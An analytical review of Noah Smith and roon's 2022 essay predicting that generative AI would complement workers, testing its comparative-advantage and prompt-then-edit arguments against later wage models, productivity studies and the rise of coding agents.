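# "Generative AI: autocomplete for everything": Noah Smith and roon's 2022 essay on AI and work

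## What the essay predicted, and when

In late 2022, Noah Smith, an American economics writer, and roon, a pseudonymous AI researcher, published the essay *Generative AI: autocomplete for everything* in Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content from a written instruction called a prompt. Smith and roon argued that it would mostly make workers more productive and would not put large numbers of them out of work. People would write the prompt, choose from what the AI offered and edit the result, a little like someone typing a message who accepts or ignores the words a phone suggests.

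Smith is an economist. On the newsletter's introductory page, *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?*, he lists doctoral study in economics at the University of Michigan, a post as assistant professor of finance at Stony Brook University and a column at Bloomberg Opinion, which he gave up in late 2021 to write the newsletter full time. Smith (2025) recalls in *Why I left Bloomberg* that he started the newsletter near the end of 2020 and had 70 paying subscribers in the first week. He calls Noahpinion "explicitly a techno-optimist blog", meaning that he thinks new technology will matter more than most people realise and will usually, though not always, be good for humanity. A regular reader would have expected roughly the conclusion the essay reaches.

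The essay describes roon only as a researcher at "a prominent AI company" who also posts humorously on Twitter. Smith (2024) later named the company in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, where he recalled writing the post with "an OpenAI engineer named Roon". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also built the model that powered GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant that is the essay's main example. If roon already worked at OpenAI in 2022, as Smith's wording suggests, the essay's strongest example ran on his employer's technology, and readers could not have learned this from the text.

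### The date, and ChatGPT

Smith and roon finished the essay in the six weeks or so before 1 December 2022, and it was not a reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November. The essay mentions a $125 million investment in the writing tool Jasper, which the company announced on 17 October (Rogenmoser, *Jasper Announces $125M Series A Funding Round*, 2022). The literary scholar Alan Jacobs quoted the essay on his blog on 1 December, and the technology journalist Charles Arthur put it at the top of his daily link digest the next day (*Start Up No.1914*). It may have gone online a few hours after ChatGPT did, but it never mentions ChatGPT and its argument doesn't depend on it.

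The omission would not have looked strange at the time. OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free research preview, mainly to collect feedback, and warned that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. Many of the company's staff did not notice the launch, according to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023). Some who did ran a betting pool on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

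Replies to the essay came quickly. Jacobs's post was critical, and the newsletter's readers argued with Smith and roon in the comments. On 16 December Alberto Romero, who writes the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, published a full response, *Generative AI: My Enhancement, Your Replacement* (2022).

### What the tools could do in late 2022

The essay names four products as examples of the new technology, and its argument relies on two of them, GitHub Copilot and the image generator Midjourney.

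Copilot worked inside a programmer's code editor, where it suggested the next line as the programmer typed and could also propose whole functions. GitHub (2022), the code-hosting company that makes Copilot, opened it to all individual developers in June 2022 for $10 a month. SiliconANGLE's *GitHub's AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers* (2022) reported that 1.2 million developers had tried the preview by then and that, according to GitHub's chief executive, Copilot wrote up to 40% of their code in popular languages such as Python. The article also cited a study from the previous December that found security vulnerabilities in as much as 40% of Copilot's output.

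Copilot ran on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text (here, publicly available code) to predict what comes next. Smith and roon give the example of an engineer who wants to turn a dataset into a scatter plot. The engineer asks in plain language, Copilot supplies the commands, which are tedious to memorise, and the engineer corrects any mistakes. They saw a division of labour between people, who reason well about what a program is for, and the AI, which is better at retaining thousands of implementation details.

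A controlled experiment published a few months later supports the claim that this saved time. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked recruited developers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript as quickly as they could. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without. That is a very large effect, but the task suited the tool because it was short, self-contained and timed. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The result is decent evidence about this one task but rather weak evidence about a programmer's working week, much of which is spent reading other people's code and finding out what is wanted.

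Midjourney, an image generator, opened to the public in July 2022. A user typed a description into the chat service Discord, got back four small images, and chose one for Midjourney to render in high resolution. A Midjourney image won the digital art competition at that year's Colorado State Fair, where the judges did not know that the program used AI. The essay lists typical faults in Midjourney's images: hands with too many or too few fingers, window panes that failed to line up, and nonsense when the prompt was too abstract. A person had to break an artistic idea down into simpler ones the system could handle, try again, and repair the details afterwards.

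The essay mentions the other two products only in its opening, as signs of a boom. Stable Diffusion was another image generator. Its maker, Stability AI, released the whole model on 22 August 2022, so people could download it and run it themselves, which they could not do with OpenAI's DALL-E (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* put the graphics memory it needed at 6.9 gigabytes, which a good home computer could provide. Jasper produced promotional copy for blogs, websites and social media. Its investors valued the company at $1.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI content platform Jasper.ai raises $125 million*.

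None of these products was an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out many steps of a job by itself, using tools such as files, a browser or a code editor. Copilot and Midjourney returned something for a person to look at, then did nothing more until the person acted on it. Smith and roon drew a general pattern of work from those two products and acknowledged how small the sample was. The sample also included only products that needed a person at every step, because no other kind that worked well was on sale yet.

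### The argument, step by step

Smith and roon begin by noting that people outside the AI industry fear AI will make their skills obsolete, and that people inside it feel guilty about building the technology. They call both feelings "probably mostly unwarranted" because they expected generative AI to be far more of a complement to workers than a substitute for them. In economists' terms, a technology complements workers if it makes their labour more valuable, and substitutes for them if it does the work in their place.

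Smith and roon first support this by pointing out that no earlier technology has caused mass unemployment, although industrial machinery, software and robots all set off panics. They explain this by distinguishing a task, which is a single activity, from a job, which is the bundle of tasks an employer pays someone to do. A metalworker in the 1700s spent much of the day hammering metal into shape by hand. Two centuries later, a machine did that task, and the metalworker still had a job but now directed the machine.

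Smith and roon draw their theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who model a job as a set of tasks. In the essay's summary of that model, a new technology can make people more productive at their existing tasks, move them to different tasks, or create new ones, and whether workers gain or lose depends on which effect dominates. This is less reassuring than its place in the essay suggests, because the model alone gives no reason to expect workers to gain. The case for optimism has to come from the historical record or from something about AI in particular.

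Smith and roon next turn to comparative advantage, the principle that even a producer who is better at everything gains by leaving some of the work to others. Computing power is limited, so AI cannot do everything at once, and they conclude that "there will always be something for humans to do".

Smith and roon treat pay separately from whether people will have work. They write that whether future jobs pay better or worse than today's depends "to some degree" on how closely AI's skills resemble human ones. If AI does things differently, they argue, people become more valuable and wages rise. They believed the AI of 2022 did things very differently. AI art contained mistakes no human artist would make, a Tesla backed into a parking space in a way no human driver would, and language models that could pass for a person in some conversations plainly did not have a person's set of skills. They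 also cite a finding from the AI company Anthropic that people working with AI assistants outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone.

Much of the argument depends on this step, which has the weakest support. Odd fingers show that the AI of 2022 made different mistakes from a human artist, but they don't show that its useful abilities were different, and those are what matter for wages. A machine that draws book covers nearly as well as an illustrator still competes with the illustrator for that work, even if its errors are stranger.

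Smith and roon base their title on this difference in skills. If AI is good at some parts of knowledge work and poor at others, they expect people to handle the beginning and the end while AI fills in the middle. In this "sandwich" workflow, as they call it, a person writes a prompt, the AI generates options, and the person chooses among them and edits.

### Forecasts and hedges

Much of the essay is a way of thinking about work, which later events can make more or less attractive but cannot refute. Some of it is more definite. Smith and roon committed themselves to at least these predictions:

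- AI will not bring mass unemployment. People who want jobs will find them, and most workers will probably end up better off than they were in 2022.
- Copilot will raise the productivity of individual programmers and will also "create more programmers generally". No software engineer, from student to expert, will work without an AI partner.
- Wages will rise, so long as AI's skills remain unlike those of people.
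- Prompting and editing will become the normal way to work across a range of creative and office occupations.

Smith and roon predict in detail how people in several occupations will use generative AI. An artist will ask for a picture of a space adventurer riding a giant rabbit on Mars, choose one of several results, and clean up the hands and hair. An industrial designer will request a 55-inch TV stand with two cabinets and refine one design from a menu. Marketers will generate copy in bulk and finish it by hand. Consultants will generate whole slide decks from a short description, and financial analysts will get spreadsheet templates with the data sources already filled in. Lawyers will "probably" draft briefs in the same way, and administrative assistants their memos and emails. Smith and roon also list architecture, graphic design and interior design, but give no details.

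The essay's most specific forecast is about Smith's own writing. He imagined that he would one day type a list of bullet points, have an AI word processor turn each into a sentence or paragraph imitating his style, and then edit the result by changing phrases and adding links. Smith and roon thought this would suit opinion writing because much of the work is finding new ways to phrase a sentence, and less of it is deciding what the sentence should say.

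The predictions have no dates or numbers, so some are hard to score. "Mass unemployment", for example, has no defined threshold. "More programmers" could mean more people in programming jobs or more people able to produce a working program, and AI could easily increase the second while reducing the first. The remark follows a passage on how much easier Copilot makes it to learn an unfamiliar language, which favours the second reading, but in an essay about employment most readers will have taken it to be about jobs.

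Smith and roon also hedged, limiting their prediction to the "near-term future". They wrote that some people would certainly lose out, and that workers and companies faced a long and difficult period of trial and error. Work might become more mechanical and less fun for people who liked making things themselves, though the wealth from AI should give them more free time to do that. They also cautioned that the historical record is no guarantee, because technology occasionally does something without precedent. AI was improving so fast that each year brought advances that would have seemed alien shortly before, and they could not rule out that a future system "might simply dominate at everything a human does".

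That last concession doesn't weaken the argument from comparative advantage, if that argument works at all, because it already assumes an AI that is better than people at everything. Smith and roon wrote "always" there, with no time limit. The concession might undermine their case for higher wages and for the prompting-and-editing workflow, which depends on AI being bad at things people are good at. They claimed this only for the systems available to them in autumn 2022.

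## Why people might keep jobs that AI does better

Smith and roon used comparative advantage to argue that people will always have work, and they explained the idea with a story about a venture capitalist called Marc.

Marc types faster than any secretary he could hire. He hires one anyway, because he earns far more by spending his time on investments than on typing letters. Economists would say that Marc has an absolute advantage in both activities, meaning that he is better than the secretary at each. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing because his opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of his time, is lower. To type for an hour, Marc would give up an hour of deal-making, while the secretary would give up something worth much less.

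Smith wrote in 2024 that he and roon had taken the example from an economics textbook by Greg Mankiw, who took it from Paul Samuelson. The example works because there is only one Marc. If he could copy himself for less than a secretary's salary, he would have the copy do the typing instead of a secretary.

### From Marc's hours to compute

Companies can copy AI systems, so AI isn't limited by working hours as Marc is. Smith and roon chose computing power, or compute, as the limit instead. They quoted roon's joke that every use of an advanced AI system means "lighting a pile of GPUs on fire" (GPUs are the chips that do the calculations). If compute is limited, its owners will put it to its most valuable uses, and people will do the remaining work.

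Smith illustrated this with numbers in his March 2024 sequel to the essay. Suppose that one unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 by running an AI electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. Using the compute for medicine would gain $1,000 but give up $2,000. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. The human doctor should keep the appointment, provided she couldn't produce more than $200 doing something else.

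Smith concluded that people might keep doing many of today's jobs indefinitely, for higher and higher pay, because AI would make society so rich. If output per person reached $10 million a year, he wrote, rich people would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. But patients' wealth alone would not let doctors charge that much, because patients would take an equally good $20 appointment with a machine unless they specifically wanted a human.

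### What the work would pay

The $20 comes from extending Smith's example, purely as an illustration, with the value of medical care held fixed. In his figures, a unit of compute does five times as much doctoring as a human does in an hour, so an hour of a doctor's work takes a fifth of a unit. At $2,000 a unit, that fifth costs $400, twice what the care is worth, so nobody would replace the doctor. If compute becomes so plentiful that a unit costs $100, the same work costs $20, and no patient has a reason to pay the doctor more than that.

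| Price of a unit of compute | Cost of doing the human doctor's hour by machine | Most the human doctor can charge |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $100 | $20 | $20 |

The doctor in the bottom row still has a comparative advantage in something and can find work, but at a tenth of her old pay or less. So the principle ensures that people can find some work, but not that it will pay a particular wage. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong's mirror site GreaterWrong, also argues that comparative advantage doesn't determine how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will receive the gains.

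One commenter on the essay replied that prices would probably fall too, so what matters is whether wages or prices fall faster. This is a fair point that the table leaves out. If cheap compute cut every price by 90%, $20 would buy what $200 buys now. But prices are unlikely to fall that much for things whose supply AI can't easily increase, such as land for housing.

### Can compute become that cheap?

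One of Smith's readers argued in 2024 that AI would become exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels had, and that comparative advantage would then stop mattering. Smith answered that it would still matter, however great the physical abundance. He argued that more AI makes society richer, and that when people spend the extra wealth, they drive up the price of whatever AI does best, which makes it wasteful to use AI for anything else.

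This is right in a narrow sense, because as long as compute is finite and has competing uses, using it for one thing means giving up another. But wages depend on the value of what is given up, and that value can keep rising only if demand for AI's best uses never runs out. The millionth unit of compute that goes into engineering would have to be worth $2,000, like the first. Normally buyers meet their most pressing needs first and later units go to less valuable uses, so the opportunity cost of compute is the value of the least valuable job it is still doing. A very rich society might keep inventing expensive new uses for AI. Smith can fairly say this could happen, but he hasn't shown that demand must stay ahead of supply forever.

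Companies will also build more compute if it earns far more than it costs to provide. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models a sudden advance that lets machines do a whole group of new tasks before anyone has built the compute for them. At first compute earns very high returns. As companies add more of it, machines displace people from the newly automated tasks and wages fall. Once everyone has moved to tasks machines still can't do, wages recover, and the return on compute drops to match the return on other investments. In the future Smith describes, AI can do everything, so people would have no such tasks to move to.

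Smith's better reply is that compute may be hard to build. He cites Rock's Law, which says that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little while factory costs have risen, so he infers that other bottlenecks limit compute. But a factory that costs twice as much can still produce cheaper computing if its output more than doubles. Rising factory costs have not stopped computing capacity from growing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reports that the world's capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and his figure for today is about a thousand times higher again.

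For now, though, the same figures support Smith's argument. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and puts the total for all the world's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup>. The computers would therefore match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The brain estimates are very rough, but even a large error would leave compute scarce compared with the brainpower of eight billion people.

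### Wages when AI can do everything

Economists have built formal models of an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain threshold, which rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so having much more of one is little use without more of the others.

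People earn a premium in this model as long as labour is scarce compared with machines. If K is the amount of capital (machines, computers, buildings), L the amount of labour, and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do, the premium lasts while

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ).

With equal amounts of capital and labour, a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital until machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, this lasts until machines can do ten elevenths of tasks. Beyond these points, the two earn the same. In the second case, wages climb steeply at first, then drop by about 85% once machines can do roughly 83% of the tasks.

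Wages fall when automation outpaces investment. Adding machines makes the remaining human work more valuable, but automating more tasks crowds people into fewer of them. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks that machines can't do and automation is slow enough for investment to keep up. If machines eventually do everything, wages collapse however much people save and invest. When Korinek and Suh simulated full automation over 20 years, wages rose slightly and then collapsed before machines had taken over the last task.

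Smith recommended this paper in an update to the 2024 post. He read it as predicting a sudden, partial collapse in wages at the end, after which people would lose the premium on their skills but "never become obsolete". That timing holds only if investment keeps pace until the last task is automated, and in the paper's simulations of AGI it didn't. He is right that wages stay above zero, but Korinek and Suh's model has no minimum cost of living, so they might still be too low to live on.

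Restrepo, whose earlier work with Daron Acemoglu supplied the essay's theory of tasks, arrives at a general version of the $20 ceiling. He finds that once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, a person's wage can be no higher than the cost of the compute needed to replicate their work. He suggests that some work, possibly in hospitality and the arts, might remain entirely human, but it would pay less than the ceiling because otherwise it would be worth automating.

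This differs from the story of Marc, in which each side specialises and the secretary does all the typing. Restrepo attributes the difference to compute growing while the human workforce doesn't. If some essential kind of work were left to people alone, it would hold back everything else, so AI ends up doing it too. He compares this to trade between a very large country and a small one. The large country makes both goods, and its costs set the prices at which the small country sells.

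Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, even as labour's share of national income fell towards zero. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so they would stay in the wider economy only if they earned at least as much there.

Restrepo's result seems to contradict the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's paper mostly because the two papers start from different points. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage under full automation equals the wage with no automation, and the collapse is a fall from the much higher wages reached in between. Restrepo also compares AGI with an economy that has no compute. A worker in 2026 would start somewhere between no automation and full automation.

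Both results get worse if people and machines need the same resource and its supply is fixed. Restrepo acknowledges that his zone without AI would then have to compete with the AI economy for the resource, and total wages could fall below their old level. He thinks this risk is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and says wages and rents together would still rise, though people who own no land wouldn't receive the rents. Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource that accounts for a tenth of output to their model. Even with an endless supply of tasks only people could do, wages peaked after about 10 years, and labour had lost its premium after 25.

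### The horse objection

Horses are the standard example of workers who lost their jobs to machines. A reader raised them in the comments on the 2022 essay, quoting *A Farewell to Alms* by the economic historian Gregory Clark. England's population of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after railways had taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines had begun driving machinery. Horses still ploughed fields, pulled carts and canal boats, and worked in mines. After the internal combustion engine arrived, their number fell to fewer than two million by 1924. Clark argues that there was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but that wage no longer covered the horse's feed.

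Comparative advantage explains who should do what to get the most output, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone earns enough to live on. People would still have a comparative advantage in something even if their labour was worth less than their food and rent, just as horses did when machines replaced them.

Smith took the objection seriously in 2024. He argued that the main problem for horses was their need for urban land for stables and people's time for their care, both of which became more valuable in other uses once there were motor vehicles. Feed mattered less, since calories were getting cheaper. For people, he thought the competition would be over energy. Owners of AI might bid up the price of energy so high that others could not afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. Only AI is limited by compute, but people need energy too, so the protection he had described would fail if making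 more compute took only more energy.

Smith answered that governments would step in, by limiting AI's use of resources or taxing its owners, because societies do not generally let most people starve while a few own everything. People do have a large advantage over horses here, since they can vote, own property and revolt. But one of Smith's own examples counts against this prediction about politics. He notes that growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. India's government, then under British rule, did not prevent those deaths.

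### From a promise of jobs to limits on data centres

Smith and roon argued in 2022 that AI businesses would keep "gobbling up more physical resources" until human workers became the scarce resource, so anyone who wanted a job would find one. They saw this growing use of resources as good for workers and did not consider whether people would need those resources themselves.

When Smith reposted his 2024 article in 2026, he wrote in a new introduction that the economic threat from AI is that "it'll gobble up all the land and energy", leaving too little for people. He complained that readers thought he had promised good jobs however capable AI became, when he had said only that they were possible if some limit applied to AI and not to people. That is a fair description of the 2024 article, which has a section on why the outcome isn't guaranteed. It doesn't fit the 2022 essay, which treated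 the limit on compute as a fact and concluded from it that people would have jobs.

In the repost, Smith also names government restrictions on the land and energy available to data centres as one kind of constraint that could preserve well-paid human work. Such restrictions might leave more energy for households. They might also keep compute expensive, which would keep the doctor nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

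Smith had proposed something similar in February 2026, in *Democratic economic policy in the age of AI*. He expected technology companies to start outbidding farmers and housebuilders for land, and wanted zoning rules that reserve some land and electricity for human use. He preferred this to the ban on new data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders had called for. A commenter objected that data centres take up very little land, which seems right for now. Electricity is the more serious concern, since data centres were using more than 7% of the US supply by August, when Smith (2026) published *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*.

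By then some states were going further than Smith wanted. *Stop banning data centers while binging Netflix and using ChatGPT* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, reported that New York had approved a one-year pause on permits for new large data centres. Texas had announced its own pause. Smith thought limits were sensible in the long run, but he warned that immediate bans would cut off the main source of American growth and put many people out of work.

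Long-run limits could also greatly reduce output. Korinek and Suh simulated a government that slows automation just enough to keep wages growing as fast as possible. In their simulation, the policy supports wages and at first reduces output only slightly, but eventually the economy forgoes almost everything it could have produced. They modelled limits on automation rather than on data centres, but any limit strict enough to hold up wages would probably involve a similar trade-off.

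## The "sandwich" of human prompt, AI output and human editing

In the essay's example of a space adventurer on a giant rabbit, the artist writes a prompt, picks one of the AI's pictures and corrects its mistakes. The prompt might ask for the artist's own style or that of a famous painter such as Frank Frazetta. Smith and roon expected the artist to keep asking for variations before changing anything by hand.

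The person first comes up with an idea and puts it in terms the AI can handle, then picks the best of the resulting pictures and repairs it. Anyone who wanted the picture can say which version they like, but a repair such as redrawing a hand takes an artist's training.

Smith and roon expected people to keep writing the prompts and editing the output because they thought AI and people were good at different things. Copilot supplied implementation details while the programmer understood the business, and Midjourney composed striking scenes but got the fingers wrong. Smith and roon present these as two cases of one pattern, but a programmer knows what a business needs from working there, and a more capable model doesn't automatically have that knowledge. Bad hands were a fault in the software, which its makers had good reason to fix.

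### Do people and AI do better together?

The only experiment Smith and roon cite for the workflow is an Anthropic study they don't name, probably the one Bowman, Hyun and colleagues describe in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Anthropic published that paper in November 2022, and it also found that people with an AI assistant did better than either people or AI alone.

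Bowman and colleagues hired ten people to answer multiple-choice questions. Five worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other five had five minutes to answer each question about a story of around 5,000 words, too little time to read it. Each person answered 100 questions with help from a chatbot and then 100 without.

| Test | Person alone | Best result by the AI alone | Person with the AI | Estimate for experts |
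|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% | 90% |
| Timed reading | 49% | 67% | 77% | 94% |

The participants did well by questioning the chatbot's answers. They learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic, and some restarted the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer. So people can improve on an AI that knows more than they do.

But the experiment was small, and its design favoured the teams. The researchers deliberately chose tests on which both unaided people and the AI did poorly. They revealed the right answer after each question, which helped participants learn which strategies worked. They also left out the best participant in each group, because these two had scored 84% and 89% without help. Both scored higher alone than the average remaining participant did with the AI.

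Bowman and colleagues use the term "sandwiching" for an unrelated method, in which researchers choose a task at which the AI is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the AI, and the experts judge afterwards whether they succeeded. Researchers hope this will help them learn how to supervise future systems that know more than any expert.

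Later evidence is less favourable to human-AI teams. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In an earlier study that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people scored 81% at identifying birds in photographs and the AI scored 73%, but together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they managed only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI,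 while people who are bad at it don't.

This is a problem for the last step of the sandwich workflow. In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's proposal. If the pattern holds generally, a human editor improves the result when people are better than AI at the task and makes it worse when AI is better. Most of the experiments involved choosing from fixed options, though. When participants had to create something, which is closer to the essay's examples, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone. There were only 34 such results, and the gain may be due to chance.

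Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using 420 papers, with similar results. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, which is mildly encouraging for the sandwich workflow, although we can't tell from the analysis whether dividing the work caused the improvement.

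### Coding: from suggested lines to agents

The Copilot experiment of early 2023 made the workflow look very promising for software, but it used one short exercise. In a later trial on real projects, developers took 19% longer with AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gave 16 developers 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

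Those developers used tools from early 2025, and programming changed a lot at the end of that year. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, said of agents in October 2025 that "they just don't work", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). In November he did about 80% of his coding by hand with autocomplete and 20% with agents. In December he did 80% with agents and 20% as edits and touch-ups. In February he wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

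People still begin and end the process when they use an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, but the AI does much more in between. Unlike the Copilot of 2022, the agent can read a project's files, change them, run the program and try again if it fails. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, in which each prompt led to about ten such actions on average.

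roon's own work changed in the same way. Asked what share of his coding AI did, he answered, "100%, I don't write code anymore", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that he had not edited a line by hand since November but still checked that the code was correct and safe, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. In Cherny's case, then, the human editing of 2022 has become checking. Both men work for companies that sell these tools, and other firms were using them less. Nolan cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions it examined from the United States.

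Smith (2026) noticed this change too. In *The Fall of the Nerds*, he recalled that AI was at first "a kind of fancy autocomplete" that helped only those who could already program. He now thought a complete novice could make a working application in hours. Experts would still have to fix security flaws and maintain software, but he expected this to feel less like a craft and more like running a factory full of machines. He compared software engineers to the master weavers whose skills the power loom made obsolete. The 2022 essay had used a much more hopeful comparison, to metalworkers who went on to direct the machines.

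It is hard to say how much faster programmers now work with AI. METR, the research organisation that ran the 2025 trial, started another in August 2025. METR (2026) estimates that AI made developers who returned from the first trial 18% faster and new recruits 4% faster, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero. They are also probably too low, because many developers wouldn't take part if they had to do some of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part left out tasks they didn't want to do without it.

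People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. Part of the difference may come from people using AI for things that were never worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a minor project. Even the lower figures could be too high, given how badly developers misjudged their speed in 2025.

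### Smith's own writing

Smith had forecast that AI would expand his bullet points into prose for him to edit. By 2026 the roles in the sandwich were reversed, with AI helping before and after the writing and Smith doing the writing himself. In *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, Smith (2026) says AI is very good at background research and proofreading and makes him more productive, but is "not yet good at writing".

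Smith explains that writing communicates a person's perspective, and that pressing a button to generate text "doesn't say what you want to say". That is a good reason not to publish whatever a chatbot produces from a one-line request, but it doesn't fully rule out his 2022 plan, in which the bullet points would have contained his perspective. The plan assumed that a writer decides what to say before finding the words. Many writers discover what they think while looking for the words, and if Smith is one of them, letting AI write the sentences would mean giving it some of the thinking too.

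Alan Jacobs had attacked the plan in his December 2022 blog post. He asked why readers would keep paying Smith if AI could write in Smith's style. They could ask Substack, which hosts the newsletter, for an essay in the style of any writer they liked. The 2022 essay doesn't answer this objection. Smith's later remark about perspective comes closest, since subscribers want to know what Smith thinks and can't learn that from an imitation. This is probably true of many of his readers, but it is less help to people who write product descriptions or routine news summaries, because their readers usually don't care who wrote them.

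### Illustration without the extra fingers

Illustrators are in a weaker position than Smith. In 2022 a client who generated a picture still needed somebody to repair it, and only the repair required being able to draw. Image generators have since improved, and extra fingers are no longer a routine problem. An art director can now write a prompt, choose a picture and use it, so the process still has a person at both ends, but that person doesn't have to be an illustrator.

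Professional skill can still matter. An illustrator may have better ideas, notice a weak composition, or keep a character looking the same through a whole book. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that combinations of people and AI did better at creative tasks because work such as art needs some inspiration, which people can provide, and a good deal of routine filling-in, which AI can do. They didn't test this hypothesis on illustrators. In their 2026 analysis, people alone and AI alone performed about equally well on creative tasks in general, so people can't assume they will be better at the creative part.

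Jacobs's objection therefore applies more strongly to illustration than to Smith's newsletter. Someone buying a picture for a book cover usually wants a good cover and doesn't much care about the illustrator's opinions. The essay's claim that AI and people have different skills was true of Midjourney in 2022, but that difference protected illustrators only until the software improved.

### Craft or drudgery

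Jacobs also complained that Smith and roon treated craft as drudgery. In their metalworker example, they assume that working metal by hand is just bashing, that directing a machine is a better way to spend the day, and that more metal is better than less. Jacobs rewrote the passage, replacing the metalworker with a writer of the 2000s "bashing" characters on a keyboard until AI came along, and concluded that Smith obviously didn't like to write.

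For programming, at least, roon would accept the description. "Programming always sucked", he wrote in 2026, adding that he didn't miss it "even slightly", according to eWeek's *Anthropic, OpenAI Engineers Say AI Now Writes 100% of Their Code* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes the technologist Ben Werdmuller, who expected a split between people excited to get their work to users sooner and people upset to lose the engineering itself, which they find meaningful. Jacobs is right that the essay overlooks the second group, though plenty of programmers evidently belong to the first.

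Smith and roon anticipated some of this, and answered that people could still be creative "for fun instead of for money". They pointed out that machine tools haven't spoiled woodworking for hobbyists, and that few people have ever earned a living from the creative work they most wanted to do. Jacobs replied that a hobby takes time and energy, which people don't have if they're working as hard as they can to pay the bills. He thought Smith and roon had assumed, without saying so, a future of abundance for everyone. They did say that the wealth from AI "should" allow more leisure, but they didn't explain how it would reach an illustrator who had lost her commissions.

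### Specifying, checking and answering for the work

In software, where agents have gone furthest, people now mostly decide what to build and check the agents' work. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe the work as their own sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI has compressed execution but left the other two layers largely intact, because a team still has to work out what users need and take responsibility for the product. Both jobs require a deep understanding of the code and the business. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which agents increased lines of code eightfold but software releases by only 30%.

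Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions also supports the essay's division between business logic and implementation. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Knowing the subject helped more than being a programmer. Of sessions by apparent novices at the task, 15% ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for everyone from intermediate upwards. Among sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software occupations and 29% for others. Claude judged both the users' expertise and the outcomes, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

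People also seem to do more than write a prompt and wait. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports in its *Cursor Insights Lab* (2026) that about a third of single-prompt conversations with its agents led to a proposed change to a project, compared with more than four fifths of conversations with 12 or more turns. Roughly 22% of the single-prompt conversations led to a change that the project accepted, compared with at least 47% of the longer ones. Going back and forth may produce better work, or people may give up early on conversations that are going badly.

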